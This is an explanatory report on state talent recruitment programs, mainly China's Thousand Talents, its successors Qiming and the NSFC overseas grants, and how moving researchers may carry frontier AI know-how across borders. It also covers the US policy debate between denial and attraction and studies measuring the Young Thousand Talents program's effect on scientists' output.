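# State Talent Recruitment Programs and the Spread of Frontier AI Capability

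## What talent programs are and how people carry AI capability across borders

A state talent recruitment program is a government-funded scheme that offers money, posts or status to experts trained or working abroad in return for work in or for the sponsoring country. China has the largest and most disputed set of these schemes. The best known is the Thousand Talents Program of 2008, but the Japan Science and Technology Agency's *Strategies for Nurturing and Supporting STI Talents in China* (2025) traces China's overseas recruitment back to the 1980s. Other governments also pay scientists to cross borders. In a 2024 memorandum, *Guidelines for Federal Research Agencies Regarding Foreign Talent Recruitment Programs*, White House science office director Arati Prabhakar named the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships and a Japanese fellowship for young scientists as schemes that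 do not conflict with American interests.

In AI, governments worry most about the frontier, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the computing systems that train them. Few people have built such models. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) maps them as a small, dense network. It traces the lineage of nearly every significant model through OpenAI, which drew its early talent mainly from Google Brain, a research group inside Google. When one of these people moves to another country, some of the ability to build a frontier model may move with them.

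American agencies do not agree on what counts as a talent program. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Foreign Government Sponsored Talent Recruitment Program* describes an effort that a foreign government organizes, manages or funds, directly or indirectly, to recruit science and technology professionals or students of any nationality, full-time or part-time. Many of these programs, but not all, ask the recruit to relocate. The Department of Energy, which owns the laboratory, had earlier included the harm in its definition, describing "any foreign-state-sponsored attempt to acquire U.S. scientific-funded research" through recruitment (DOE 2019). A Japanese agency treats the Chinese programs as personnel policy and searches them for ideas that Japan might copy. The laboratory's neutral wording is the better starting point because it leaves open how much knowledge the programs acquire and how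 often they do so unlawfully. US law has a separate category, the malign foreign talent recruitment program, for programs that a country of concern sponsors on improper terms, such as a duty to hide the contract.

### Private hiring, going home and spying

A private employer that recruits abroad spends its own money for its own ends. The law and security site Lawfare describes nine-figure pay packages for top AI researchers. A typical state offer is more like the one described in *Safeguarding Academia* (2025), by the National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC), which leads US counterintelligence. In its account, a government-backed recruitment center in China offered a materials expert at a US government laboratory subsidized housing, free education for the family and $550,000 a year in research funding.

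American rules distinguish the two less clearly than ordinary speech does. Prabhakar's definition covers pay, research money, free travel or honorific titles from any organization "based in" a foreign country, even if the government there does not directly sponsor the arrangement. Read literally, it would include a salary from a private startup in Toronto. Prabhakar exempted conference talks, open publication, sabbaticals and prizes such as the Nobel, but a count of "participants" based on this wording would still mix ministry recruits with ordinary employees. Critics have criticized the rules as both too narrow and too strict. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025), majority staff of a House committee on China called the Pentagon's list of five threatening talent programs "wildly underinclusive", while the American Physical Society complained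 in 2021 that research security rules were driving researchers out of international collaborations.

Some people return home without a talent program persuading them. When Yang Zhilin finished his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2019, Apple was interested in hiring him and postdoctoral posts were open at Stanford and MIT. He returned to China instead, where he founded the AI company Moonshot. His supervisor, Russ Salakhutdinov, recalled that Yang expected to regret it for life if he never tried to start a company. The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026) describes such entrepreneurs as seeing better prospects in China than in Silicon Valley. *The returnees* (Liu, 2026) reports that a growing number of AI researchers are making the same move. Counts of returnees include both people like Yang and people persuaded by a grant, so a rising total is weak evidence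 that any program works.

Espionage depends on what a person takes and for whom. NCSC tells universities that association with a talent plan is not in itself illegal, but that stealing trade secrets, breaking export controls and lying to a funder about the affiliation are crimes. Talent recruitment and espionage do overlap. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, names Xiaoqing Zheng at General Electric and Xiaorong You at Coca-Cola and Eastman Chemical as talent plan recruits who tried to steal trade secrets. Spies can also pose as private recruiters. NCSC describes a South Korean consulting firm that offered US semiconductor experts more than $300 an hour to advise unnamed clients and turned out to be a front for China's military.

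### What a moving researcher carries

Every trained researcher brings skill in published methods, which anyone can learn from papers, textbooks and public code. This skill takes years to acquire and is valuable where few people have it, but much less so in a country whose own universities teach the same material.

Tacit knowledge is know-how that moves with people because it is hard to write down. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) classes much AI expertise as tacit: engineers learn it by working in places that are already good at the task, and take it with them when they leave. One example is knowing which training runs failed. A company that trains a large model tries many combinations of model design, data mixture and training settings, and some that look fine in a small test become unstable at full size, after weeks of expensive computing. The published paper usually describes only the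 combination that worked. If a rival laboratory has ten plausible designs, only one of which will train well, and money to try three, choosing at random gives it a 30 percent chance of finding the good one. A recruit who can rule out six of the bad designs raises that chance to 75 percent, even without bringing any files.

Trade secrets are information that a company protects and profits from keeping to itself, such as source code, the trained parameters of a closed model or the design of a computing cluster. Trade secret law does not cover general skill. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that nondisclosure agreements can limit the sharing of specific information but do not stop expertise and general insight from spreading as researchers change jobs. Knowledge from failed runs is harder to classify. Under the official comment on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for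 most US state trade secret law, expensive research proving that a process will not work can be a trade secret. A spreadsheet of failed experiments would probably qualify, but an engineer's sense that a certain design works badly at scale is much harder to police.

Finally, researchers who leave a leading laboratory take their contacts with them. They know who there is good, who is unhappy and whom to call about a stubborn problem, which is valuable because the network of people behind frontier models is small. Under US law, a contract that requires recruits to bring in others is one of the features that can mark a talent program as malign.

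Research on other industries supports the idea that know-how moves with people. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) reviews evidence that firms gain technical know-how by recruiting engineers from more knowledgeable employers, known as "learning by hiring", and that restrictions on mobility reduce what firms can absorb. That evidence covers moves between firms, whereas moves between countries also involve visas, export law and often different equipment, so the effect may differ in size.

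### The other channels

People are one of several routes by which AI capability spreads. AI researchers publish a great deal, and their papers spread methods. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, provide a finished capability, though usually without the data and failed attempts behind it. A developer can also query a rival's model many thousands of times and train its own model to imitate the answers, a technique called distillation. Chips are another route, since training a frontier model requires large numbers of them, and the United States restricts their export for that reason. Better algorithms can make up for some missing hardware; *Mutually Assured Deregulation* gives the example of a model trained on H800s, a chip that falls under those restrictions. Information also spreads through break-ins, such as the 2023 breach at OpenAI that exposed details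 of its internal AI development.

These channels reinforce one another. Somebody has to understand the paper, adapt the downloaded model and keep the chips running, and a person who has done it before does it faster. So when a Chinese laboratory narrows the gap with an American one, that alone does not show which channel was responsible. Tighter borders also restrict the movement of people more than the spread of papers and model files. Li, a scholar at Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies, expected elite researchers and founders to keep crossing borders while students and mid-career engineers found it harder. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," Li said, as quoted in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026).

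### From an offer to a capability

For a talent program to spread capability, four things have to happen in order. The program has to reach a suitable person, and its offer has to change that person's decision about moving. The person then has to bring something scarce at the destination, and the new employer has to be able to use it. A failure at any step prevents this, however much the government has spent.

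Reaching potential recruits is the easy part of a talent program, but even there the results can disappoint. Over the past two years, China has introduced a visa for scientists and offered generous research grants to foreigners. *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one person had made the opposite journey. The ratio alone does not show how many people never heard of an offer and how many heard and declined.

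A program's *additionality* is the part of an outcome that would not have happened without the program, so it measures whether the program changed a researcher's decision. Let P₁ be the probability that a researcher moves with the offer, and P₀ the probability that the same researcher moves without it. The offer's additionality for that researcher is P₁ − P₀. If a Chinese city had given Yang Zhilin a settling-in grant at the airport, it would have listed him as a success, but the grant's additionality for his move would have been zero because he had already decided to move.

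Nobody can observe both probabilities for one person, so a researcher has to compare recruits with similar people who received no offer, or who received one and declined. Both comparisons are imperfect. Some people may decline because they have better prospects abroad, and comparing recruits with them can make the recruits look worse than they should or the program look less effective than it was. Additionality can also be partial. An offer may bring a return forward by five years or turn a summer visit into a permanent post. It may also give a bigger laboratory to a scientist who was coming home anyway, in which case the money has a real effect, but not on migration.

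How scarce a returnee's skills are depends on the expertise the destination already has. *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (Hsiao, 2026) describes a Hoover Institution and Stanford study that found China now produces frontier researchers who never trained, worked or published abroad. As their number grows, a returnee's skill with published methods adds less, and more of the returnee's value comes from what they learned inside a foreign laboratory.

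AI know-how tends to fit the place where people learned it. *AI Spillover is Different* acknowledges that this expertise may be more context-specific than older kinds of computing skill. An engineer who learned to keep a training run stable across tens of thousands of chips can apply less of that skill at a laboratory with two thousand. A part-time recruit who visits for a few weeks a year also has little time to teach others.

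A talent program can recruit many more people than it causes to carry capability across borders. Suppose a ministry approaches 1,000 researchers and 200 accept, which is the number its annual report would show. If 120 of them would have come anyway, the program changed 80 decisions. If half of those 80 know something the country lacks, and half of those 40 have employers with the machines and colleagues to apply it, then 20 people have carried capability because of the program.

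### Denial and attraction

Governments of the countries these people leave can respond with visas, export rules, prosecutions, pay and research funding. There are two broad views of how to use these tools.

Denial policy, also called the nonproliferation approach, uses visas, export rules and prosecutions to stop knowledge from reaching a rival. NCSC argues that acquiring top talent can be worth more than acquiring the technology itself, because it saves a competitor years of work. ITIF (2025) calls insiders the most damaging channel of Chinese espionage and holds that recruitment schemes have turned engineers at US firms into conduits for trade secrets. Supporters also point to the law's weakness on tacit knowledge. If a court cannot make an engineer forget what a failed run looked like, they reason, the only dependable control is a government's decision about who may enter the laboratory.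 On this view, a screening rule that turns away some harmless students can still be justified, since officials cannot tell in advance who will go home or come under pressure from a foreign state, and even a delay helps in a fast-moving field. The Center for Immigration Studies, a US think tank, argues that visa limits on Chinese students benefit national security and American students alike, though the source for its position here is a hostile Global Times editorial, People's Daily Online's *Will fewer Chinese students make the US 'safer'?* (2026).

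Attraction policy uses visas, pay and research funding to bring capable people in and keep them. Its supporters point to what a country gains, and what its rival loses, when a researcher arrives. The Congressional Research Service cites figures showing that more than a fifth of the US workforce in science, technology, engineering and mathematics is foreign-born, and its analysts warn that controls meant to protect security can also damage it by slowing discovery. A student who is refused a visa may well do the same work for a competitor. Supporters add that the United States has less to withhold than it once did. The study Hsiao describes concludes that visa curbs and export controls alone can no longer close the talent gap with China. The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors restraint in foreign policy, argues in *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* that China now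 leads in much of science, so a blanket cutoff deprives Americans of access to Chinese work and knowledge of what China is doing. Paola Sapienza, in the Hoover Institution's *America Is Closing the Door to Talent* (2026), warns that while the public argues about the border, officials are rewriting the rules the United States has long used to recruit the world's best technical people.

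## China's programs from Thousand Talents to Qiming

China's first schemes for bringing researchers home offered small grants. In 1987 the State Education Commission, now the Ministry of Education, began funding young professors who returned from study abroad. By the end of 2003 it had paid 144 million yuan to 2,218 of them, an average of about 65,000 yuan each, according to the US National Academies' *International Talent Programs in the Changing Global Environment* (2024). The report's history of the Chinese schemes draws on the work of the China scholar David Zweig.

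The Chinese Academy of Sciences, which runs a large network of state research institutes, offered far more money in 1994. Its Hundred Talents Program gave scientists under 45 more than 2 million yuan each to start their research. At first the Academy let recruits keep a job elsewhere. It ended that option around 2004 because too many accepted the award and then rarely appeared at the institute.

In 1998 the Ministry of Education opened the Changjiang Scholar Program, which paid for endowed professorships at Chinese universities. It added part-time positions when few scholars would commit to full-time ones. The ministry also paid for short visits by Chinese researchers living abroad, and later ran a contest for their business projects. Of the 2,528 projects shortlisted between 2006 and 2018, 448 moved to China. Established scientists were more willing to take Chinese money than to give up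 a position abroad, and every later program had to deal with that preference.

### The Thousand Talents Program

Of the Chinese students who earned American doctorates in science or technology in 2002, 92 percent were still in the United States in 2007, according to the US Department of Energy's Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education. In 2007 Li Yuanchao became head of the Communist Party's Organization Department, which controls official appointments. He believed that such graduates would return sooner, and full-time, if the Party itself took charge of bringing them back.

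The Thousand Talents Program of 2008 aimed to bring in 1,000 academics, executives and entrepreneurs under 55. City Party committees listed the skills their cities lacked, and the central authorities pressed each city to publicly announce a recruitment target. The city of Beijing promised 500 recruits in five years, Guangzhou 300 and inland Jinan 150, a number the National Academies describe as more than Jinan could manage. Officials reportedly did not lose promotions for missing these targets. The Party also took over much of an earlier Ministry of Education plan, in which education counselors at Chinese embassies were to list Chinese-born experts in their area and find out who was "inclined to return".

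Li's expectation that recruits would return full-time proved wrong. Zweig and his colleagues studied 501 of the program's first 1,500 recruits and found that 73.5 percent took part only part-time. The program had reached people of the right standing but had not persuaded most of those in the sample to move.

In 2010 the government added a youth branch, the Young Thousand Talents Program, for academics under 40 with at least three years of postdoctoral research. Recruits received a one-time award of 500,000 yuan and between 1 and 3 million yuan to start a laboratory, and host universities or local governments usually matched the package. Researchers at that age often have no permanent post to give up, so a grant of this size is more likely to change their decision about moving than a tenured professor's.

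Observers disagree about whom Thousand Talents was for. In a November 2019 report, the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded that the program targeted researchers in the United States regardless of ethnicity or citizenship. The National Academies find that China's programs have concentrated on Chinese nationals and the Chinese diaspora from the start. The rules allowed the recruitment of both groups, since a separate branch recruited a small number of eminent foreigners. But recruiting through personal ties seems to have worked better than publicity, and this would favor people who already had friends and former teachers in China.

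### How recruitment works

Scientists usually cannot apply to these programs alone. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has translated and summarized nine Chinese program documents from 2011 to 2020, and several require the employer to apply. Under the youth branch, an institution such as the Chinese Academy of Sciences had to find a candidate overseas and nominate them. In three 2020 programs for foreign experts, a company, university or research institute applied for the person it wanted to hire.

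Nomination makes it harder to measure how many researchers moved because of a program. By the time officials judge an application, the researcher and the employer have already talked and found each other acceptable. Some applicants were therefore close to moving before the state offered anything.

The programs pay recruits according to their tier. In 2014 the Chinese Academy of Sciences renewed its Hundred Talents Program as the Pioneer Initiative, which had three tiers. Academic leaders received 7 million yuan, plus 1 million to build a team, and technical specialists received 1 to 2 million. Young recruits started with 800,000 yuan for two years, and their institutes added at least 500,000. The Academy then reviewed the young recruits and gave those it kept another 2 million.

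Thousand Talents paid full-time recruits a settlement allowance of 1 to 1.5 million yuan, 3.5 million yuan in research funds and 400,000 yuan a year on top of salary. Part-time recruits received 500,000 yuan for research, 30,000 yuan for each month they spent in China and the use of an apartment. Over three years, a full-time recruit cost the program 5.7 to 6.2 million yuan, while a part-time recruit who came for two months a year cost about 680,000 yuan, plus the apartment. For the cost of one full-time recruit, an official could sign eight or nine of these visitors, each of whom counted as a recruit. Universities also found jobs for spouses and schools for children, and some helped recruits buy a home.

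Part-time contracts caused most of the trouble with foreign governments. According to the National Academies, American officials found part-time programs much more problematic than full-time ones because they allow repeated transfers of knowledge. A researcher who travels back and forth can pass on new knowledge every year, instead of once, and may set up a laboratory in China that mirrors the one abroad. Part-time recruits are also more useful to the sponsor in a field that moves as fast as AI, because those who still work in a leading laboratory keep learning about its latest discoveries.

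Some Thousand Talents contracts had non-disclosure clauses that barred recruits from telling their home university or government about the award. The Senate subcommittee concluded that the contracts violated the values of American research and that members of the program had willfully failed to disclose their membership. It also described contracts that encouraged recruits to run "shadow labs" in China doing the same research that American agencies were funding. US law now penalizes malign recruitment programs, which it defines partly by such terms. Many recruits never signed contracts like these, or signed them and broke no rule, because they resigned from their jobs abroad and moved to Chinese universities.

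Beyond its embassies, China searches for candidates through "talent-recruitment stations" around the world. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, counted more than 600. The United States had the most, with 146. Germany and Australia had 57 each, and Britain, Canada, Japan and France each had more than 40. ASPI's *Turning the spotlight on China's global effort to recruit scientists* (2020) explains that a station is usually an overseas organization or company under contract to part of the Chinese government, rather than an office staffed by Chinese officials. The overseas partner receives up to 30,000 Australian dollars a year for running costs and a large bonus for each person it recruits. The bonus gives it a reason to propose as many candidates as possible, whether or not they have scarce skills or knowledge.

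### The end of public naming, and Qiming

For the Thousand Talents Program's first ten years, membership was a public honor. State newspapers praised the recipients, and the title raised a professor's standing among colleagues. As American investigators began looking into members, the Party forbade references to the program and then rebranded it in 2018, according to CSET. Ministries deleted related pages from their websites. A list of programs that Zweig copied from the official Thousand Talents site in October 2019 is also no longer online.

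Thousand Talents had two successors. In 2019 the government merged five of its branches, including the youth branch and the part-time track, into one of them, the High-End Foreign Expert Recruitment Program. The Ministry of Science and Technology publicly issued the program's application notice and gave priority to people who might achieve breakthroughs in "stranglehold" fields, the Chinese term for technologies that foreign suppliers can withhold from China.

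The other successor, Qiming, is much less visible. Reuters' *China quietly recruits overseas chip talent as US tightens curbs* (2023) identified the program, which is under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, as the main replacement for Thousand Talents. Its reporters reviewed more than 500 government documents from 2019 to 2023 and spoke to three people with knowledge of the matter, who declined to be named. Qiming means "enlightenment", and Japan's science agency, JST, lists an "Enlightenment Plan" beside Thousand Talents among China's schemes for attracting people from overseas. Qiming does not publish its recipients' names or appear on central government websites. Reuters' sources attributed this to the sensitivity of the work, which includes semiconductors and fields that China treats as classified.

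The typical signing bonus is 3 to 5 million yuan, or $420,000 to $700,000, with a subsidy for buying a home. That is about three times the old settlement allowance, though the two figures may not cover the same things. Higher pay would make sense if recruits no longer receive public prestige and now face greater legal risk. One of the sources told Reuters that most successful applicants had studied at leading American universities and held at least one doctorate.

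Qiming cannot be kept entirely secret because it has to recruit strangers. Reuters found more than a dozen advertisements for it on LinkedIn and the Chinese site Zhihu. On ResearchGate, a social network for academics, a headhunting firm in Hangzhou sought help in finding 5,000 overseas researchers for Chinese companies. The firm mentioned rewards of up to 15 million yuan for each researcher and promised "diamonds, bags, cars, and houses" to anyone who recommended a successful candidate. Headhunters have reason to exaggerate, so the advertisement is poor evidence of what the ministry pays. The Beijing Institute of Technology also identified one of its associate professors on its website as a 2021 Qiming recipient.

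Local governments add their own money to the national offer. Zhejiang province launched the Kunpeng Plan in 2019 to attract 200 technology experts in five years. Wenzhou will invest up to 200 million yuan, about $28 million, in a single Kunpeng recruit, including the personal reward, start-up funding and housing. In Huzhou, an employer whose candidate wins a place in Qiming can collect up to 1.5 million yuan from the city or district. One recruit can therefore bring money to the ministry's program, the province's program, the employer and a headhunter, and each will report the recruit as a success.

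Large offers did not produce a rush of returnees. Thousands of people applied to Qiming and related programs, but Reuters could not establish how many joined. Zhejiang Daily reported in June 2022 that Kunpeng had recruited 48 of its planned 200. Zhuji, a smaller city in the same province, had more than 200 applicants for talent programs in 2022, mostly for Qiming, but only eight of the previous year's successful candidates had come to China. According to Reuters' sources, Chinese chip experts abroad worried about the political environment, China's weaker position in the industry and programs that "could change overnight". Some feared American investigators, or expected that joining would close off careers elsewhere. Chinese companies offered some of these people jobs in their overseas operations instead, an arrangement one source considered safer.

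American pressure therefore probably deterred some recruits, as supporters of denial policy would hope, but it also made the programs harder to monitor. The National Academies report that the Pentagon has stopped updating its lists of Chinese talent programs because the programs' names change so often.

### The programs that still advertise

Only part of the system is secret. The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), the main state funder of basic research, openly runs the Excellent Young Scientists Fund (Overseas), a grant for young scientists abroad. NSFC's applicant guide, *国家自然科学基金优秀青年科学基金项目（海外）项目指南* (2026), lists grants of 1 to 3 million yuan over three years. Applicants must have a doctorate and have been born in 1986 or later. They should normally have worked for 36 consecutive months at a well-known university, research institute or company laboratory outside China.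 Foreigners with no Chinese ancestry may apply. These terms are very close to those of the old Thousand Talents youth branch.

The rules on outside employment are much stricter than under Thousand Talents. A successful applicant must resign from the overseas job and work full-time in China for at least three years. Time abroad does not count toward the required 36 months abroad if the applicant was also drawing a salary in China. A scientist can hold only one national talent award of the same level and cannot later apply for a lower one. An American university would have little reason to complain about a recruit who followed these rules, since the recruit would no longer work there.

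Employers still control who can apply. Researchers fill in the form themselves, but they first need a contract or letter of intent from a Chinese institution, which checks and submits the application. People who have returned to China since January 1, 2025 are also eligible under the guide, so some of the money can go to scientists who had already returned without it.

Universities compete for these candidates by adding to the national funding. In its *Call for Applications 2026 NSFC Excellent Young Scientists Fund Program (Overseas)* (2026), Shanghai Jiao Tong University's low-carbon college promises at least one yuan of university funding for every yuan from NSFC. With the largest NSFC grant, a recruit's research funds would total at least 6 million yuan. The college also offers a tenure-track associate professorship with the right to supervise doctoral students, furnished housing, schooling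 for children and care from 13 medical institutions.

City programs are more explicit about AI. Shanghai's Pujiang Project has a category for "specially and urgently needed talent", and AI is one of its eight fields for 2026, along with integrated circuits and quantum technology. The Shanghai government's *Applications open for the 2026 Shanghai Magnolia Talent Program Pujiang Project* (2026) sets the grant at 300,000 yuan for one person, or 500,000 for a team of at least three people who were hired together by one employer or are founding a company. Recruits must be 45 or younger and spend at least nine months a year in the city. Hiring a whole team could suit AI well, because people who have trained models together already share much of the know-how that a single engineer would have to teach new colleagues. But the team grant, about $74,000, is far smaller than the nine-figure packages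 that American companies have offered individual AI researchers. Shanghai also accepts researchers who entered China as early as January 2023, so here too some of the money goes to people who had already decided to come.

### How many people the programs recruited

Chinese authorities published totals until the late 2010s, and outsiders have had to estimate them since. ASPI's 2020 study *Hunting the phoenix*, also the source for the count of recruitment stations, gives the best-known figure, citing official Chinese statistics.

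| What the figure counts | Number | Date | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hundred Talents awards | 2,145, of which about 1,930 to people from abroad | First two decades from 1994 | Official | National Academies |
| Thousand Talents recruits | About 5,200 | End of 2015 | Official | National Academies |
| Thousand Talents recruits | 7,000 to 8,000 | 2018 | Estimate, partly from Chinese media | National Academies |
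| Youth branch recruits | 3,535 | By 2018 | Compiled by scholars from program data | National Academies |
| Recruits to all programs, national and local | Almost 60,000 | 2008 to 2016 | Official | ASPI |
| Programs in operation | 13 national, at least 183 local | 2019 | From an official website, now offline | National Academies |
| Programs in operation | More than 250 | 2020 | Estimate | CSET |
| Qiming recruits | Unknown; thousands applied | 2023 | Unknown | Reuters |

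The official statistics behind the total of almost 60,000 refer to "overseas professionals", some of whom were entrepreneurs or managers, whereas ASPI's own summary of its study refers to more than 60,000 scientists. ASPI estimates that local programs may attract as many as seven times more scientists than national ones, so most people in the total probably had no connection to Thousand Talents. The youth branch was part of Thousand Talents, so adding the two rows together would count many people twice.

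Stacking causes more double counting. The low-carbon college at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reports that its 26 full-time faculty members have been selected for talent programs more than 40 times, including six national and 22 city selections. Adding up each program's recruits would count those 26 people as 40 or more. The totals also don't separate professors who moved to China permanently from those who spent two months there, or show how many recruits worked on AI. They can show that the Chinese state made a very large effort, but they are a poor guide to how much frontier capability it acquired.

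### Visas and the 15th Five-Year Plan

China has also been widening visa access for foreigners not chosen by a talent program. In 2013 it created the R visa for senior foreign experts whose professions and employers appear on official lists, and in 2017 it extended the category to more scientists and entrepreneurs. The State Council announced the K visa, for younger people, in August 2025, and it took effect that October. It is open to young foreigners who have at least a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics from a recognized university or research institute, or who teach or do research in those fields at one.

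Applicants for a K visa need no invitation from a Chinese employer, unlike applicants to the older programs, who had to be nominated. A graduate can therefore enter China before looking for a position. However, the visa comes with no grant, and the government's list of permitted activities covers exchanges, entrepreneurship and business but does not clearly include ordinary employment. The visa makes it easier to explore opportunities in China, but gives a researcher with a good position elsewhere little reason to leave it.

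The 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets national policy for 2026 to 2030, treats talent as a means to technological self-reliance. In the Chinese government's *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要* (2026), the chapter on education, science and talent is in the part on self-reliance, just after chapters on core technologies and on companies' role in innovation. CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster's international channel, reports that the plan includes better support for overseas experts and that the government will explore a high-skilled immigration system for researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs, wording that does not commit it to a date or a number. The plan's domestic measures would make it easier for researchers to start companies, take part-time roles in industry and move between cities without losing their social security.

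Strider's *The PRC's 15th Five-Year Plan* gives a more dramatic account, describing a "New Thousand Talents Program" that the city of Beijing would launch to recruit 1,000 top scientists in AI and other fields, mainly from the United States and Europe. Strider sells security services to organizations worried about Chinese recruitment, so it has a commercial interest in the threat. If the city goes ahead, it will return to public use a name that the central government abandoned.

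### China's own account

China's government describes its programs as ordinary competition for talent. It has said through Xinhua, the state news agency, that Thousand Talents was meant to build an innovation-driven economy and encourage people to move, while respecting intellectual property. It dismisses American charges of technology theft as politically motivated. Xinhua's *'China Magnet' attracts growing interest from global talent* (2026) barely mentions state funding. Its leading example is a Salvadoran engineer who took a master's degree in China and now works for a robotics company there. A recruiter told Xinhua that global interest in working in China has more than doubled in two years, and attributed this to layoffs at foreign technology companies and the growth of China's industries. ABC 17 News describes a People's Daily editorial that pitched China to foreign academics as American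 policy became less welcoming, and notes that some recent moves to China began before Donald Trump returned to office.

The National Academies lend this account some support by citing Zweig's view that Thousand Talents was originally meant to create an innovative society, not to steal American technology. ASPI takes nearly the opposite position. It holds that misconduct and hidden transfers are a feature of the programs, and points out that agencies supervising recruitment have themselves been implicated in espionage. Xi Jinping made the political side of the work explicit in 2015, when he called overseas students a new focus of United Front work, the Party's effort to win over and manage groups outside its ranks.

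A grant that requires recruits to resign from their jobs abroad, and whose rules are on a public website, is hard to distinguish from what other countries offer. A contract that forbids a professor to tell an employer about a second job is different from those offers, whatever its purpose. Qiming's secrecy is harder to interpret. It may conceal improper transfers, but it would also protect lawful recruits from investigators, which some of the scientists in Reuters' account wanted. Without a public list of recipients, a foreign university has to rely on its employees to disclose whether they have joined.

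## What the Young Thousand Talents program achieved

The youth branch left better records than any other part of Thousand Talents. Its website named the recipients and their host institutions, and economists have recovered the lists for 2011 to 2017 from an internet archive. Recipients had to move to China full-time, so researchers can date each move and compare the scientist's papers before and after it.

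*Bootstrapping Science?* (Ash, Cai and colleagues, 2022) reports 16,190 applications, 3,589 awards and 3,083 recipients who took up their posts. The average recipient was 34.6 years old, had held a doctorate for five and a half years and had published about 22 papers in the previous five years. About 60 percent had done postdoctoral research in the United States, and 39 percent had earned their doctorates in China before going abroad.

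### Who accepted and who declined

Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang published the best-known evaluation in *Science* in 2023. They began with the 721 recipients of the first four rounds, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's return incentive scheme lures young scientists*. One group was the 339 people who had foreign doctorates, accepted the award and then did research in China for at least five years, and the other was 73 people who declined and stayed abroad. The remaining 309 recipients were in neither group. The five-year rule probably makes the program look better than it was, since it excludes anyone who returned, struggled and left sooner.

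In *Evaluating the Success of China's "Young Thousand Talents" STEM Recruitment Program*, the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions gives the two groups' records at the time of the offer:

| Before the move | Accepted | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| Papers per year | 2.39 | 2.93 |
| Held a faculty post abroad | 14% | 89% |
| Research grants per year, in 2010 dollars | $4,439 | $30,365 |
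| Rank in output among early-career US scientists with Chinese surnames | Top 15% | Top 10% |

The people who accepted were good scientists, and more than half had doctorates from the world's top 100 programs in their fields, but most worked in someone else's laboratory. The award offered them their own laboratory, which most of those who declined already had. HKU Business School (2023), where Wang teaches, describes the program as extremely attractive to young expatriates who could run a laboratory but lacked the money.

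The table probably understates the gap between recruits and the top of the field, because it omits scientists who would not have applied, such as those with secure posts at Stanford and no wish to leave.

### Output after the move

The scientists who declined were too strong to be a fair comparison for the returnees' later work. So Shi, Liu and Wang matched each returnee with scientists who had stayed in universities abroad, had earned a doctorate at the same institution in the same field and period, and had similar early records of papers and citations. If two scientists have similar records before one of them moves, a later difference between them is evidence about the move.

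Over the seven years after their return, the recruits published 27 percent more papers than their matches, and they also led in high-impact journals. They were first author slightly less often than their matches but last author on 2.4 times as many papers. In laboratory sciences, the last author is usually the head of the group. Axios' *China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says* (2023) reports that the gains were largest in chemistry, the life sciences and engineering, and that mathematicians and theoretical physicists, who need little equipment, showed no such gains.

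Funding and staff explain most of the recruits' publishing lead. When the three economists held research funding and team size constant, the recruits published only 1.4 times as many last-author papers as their matches, so about 70 percent of the lead disappeared. On total papers, the recruits then "barely outperformed" their peers, according to the article as quoted by Inside Higher Ed. The program provided the grants and students, so this result does not mean that it failed. It does suggest that the same people might have done nearly as well abroad with similar support, and Wang treats it as a comment on how badly the United States and Europe fund young scientists.

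Shi, Liu and Wang measured the combined effect of moving to China and receiving the award. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two in *Talent hat, cross-border mobility, and career development in China*. "Talent hat" is Chinese academic slang for a title like Young Thousand Talents. They searched the publication records of 2.6 million scholars for two groups to compare with 1,563 recipients: scientists who also moved to China but did not have the title, and scientists who did not move between countries. For each recipient, they found up to 200 movers and 300 non-movers in the same discipline, with careers of similar length and similar totals of papers and citations. They then built a synthetic control, a weighted average of these candidates, with weights chosen so that its yearly output before the move matched the recipient's as closely as possible.

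Recipients published about 0.9 more papers a year than comparable scientists who moved without the title, and received 18 percent more citations. Compared with scientists who never moved, they published 2.1 more papers a year and received 34 percent more citations. The title therefore seems to account for a little under half of the second lead in papers and a little over half of the second lead in citations, although the two comparisons use different groups of people, so one cannot strictly be subtracted from the other. The advantage was small at first, while recruits hired students and bought equipment, and reached about three papers a year by the sixth year.

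Selection remains a problem. When Huang and colleagues compared papers, they found close matches among the untitled movers for only 555 recipients, and the strongest recipients may have had no counterpart. The experts who read the applications and interviewed candidates could also see promise that a count of earlier papers would miss. If they chose well, some of the recipients' later lead predated the award. An error in the other direction is also likely, because Chinese universities and cities were giving their own packages to people who had missed the national title. Huang and colleagues offer this as one reason the advantage shrank in later rounds. The other is that recent recruits had had less time to pull ahead.

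### The conflicting estimate

Ash and colleagues found a less favorable result. They looked for researchers of suitable age with Chinese surnames and overseas experience who had never held the award, and trained a statistical model to estimate how likely each was to have joined. They then paired every recruit with the most similar non-recruit and compared how much each person's output changed. This method, known as difference-in-differences, removes any fixed gap between the two people and any trend they share.

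The recruits' output fell during the first three years after the move. In years four to six they published 13.5 percent more papers than their pairs, which offset the early loss and left an effect of roughly zero over the whole period.

The disagreement with the *Science* study comes partly from who was in the sample. Ash and colleagues included recruits with Chinese doctorates, whom Shi, Liu and Wang left out, and found that the program helped them less than recruits with foreign doctorates. They also included recruits who stayed only briefly at their new institution, and their data ended a year earlier, just as the recruits were moving ahead. Leaving out recruits with Chinese doctorates is a serious omission in a study of returnees. Tian (2016), in *Brain circulation, diaspora and scientific progress*, found that returnees with domestic rather than foreign degrees drove the growth of China's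 research output.

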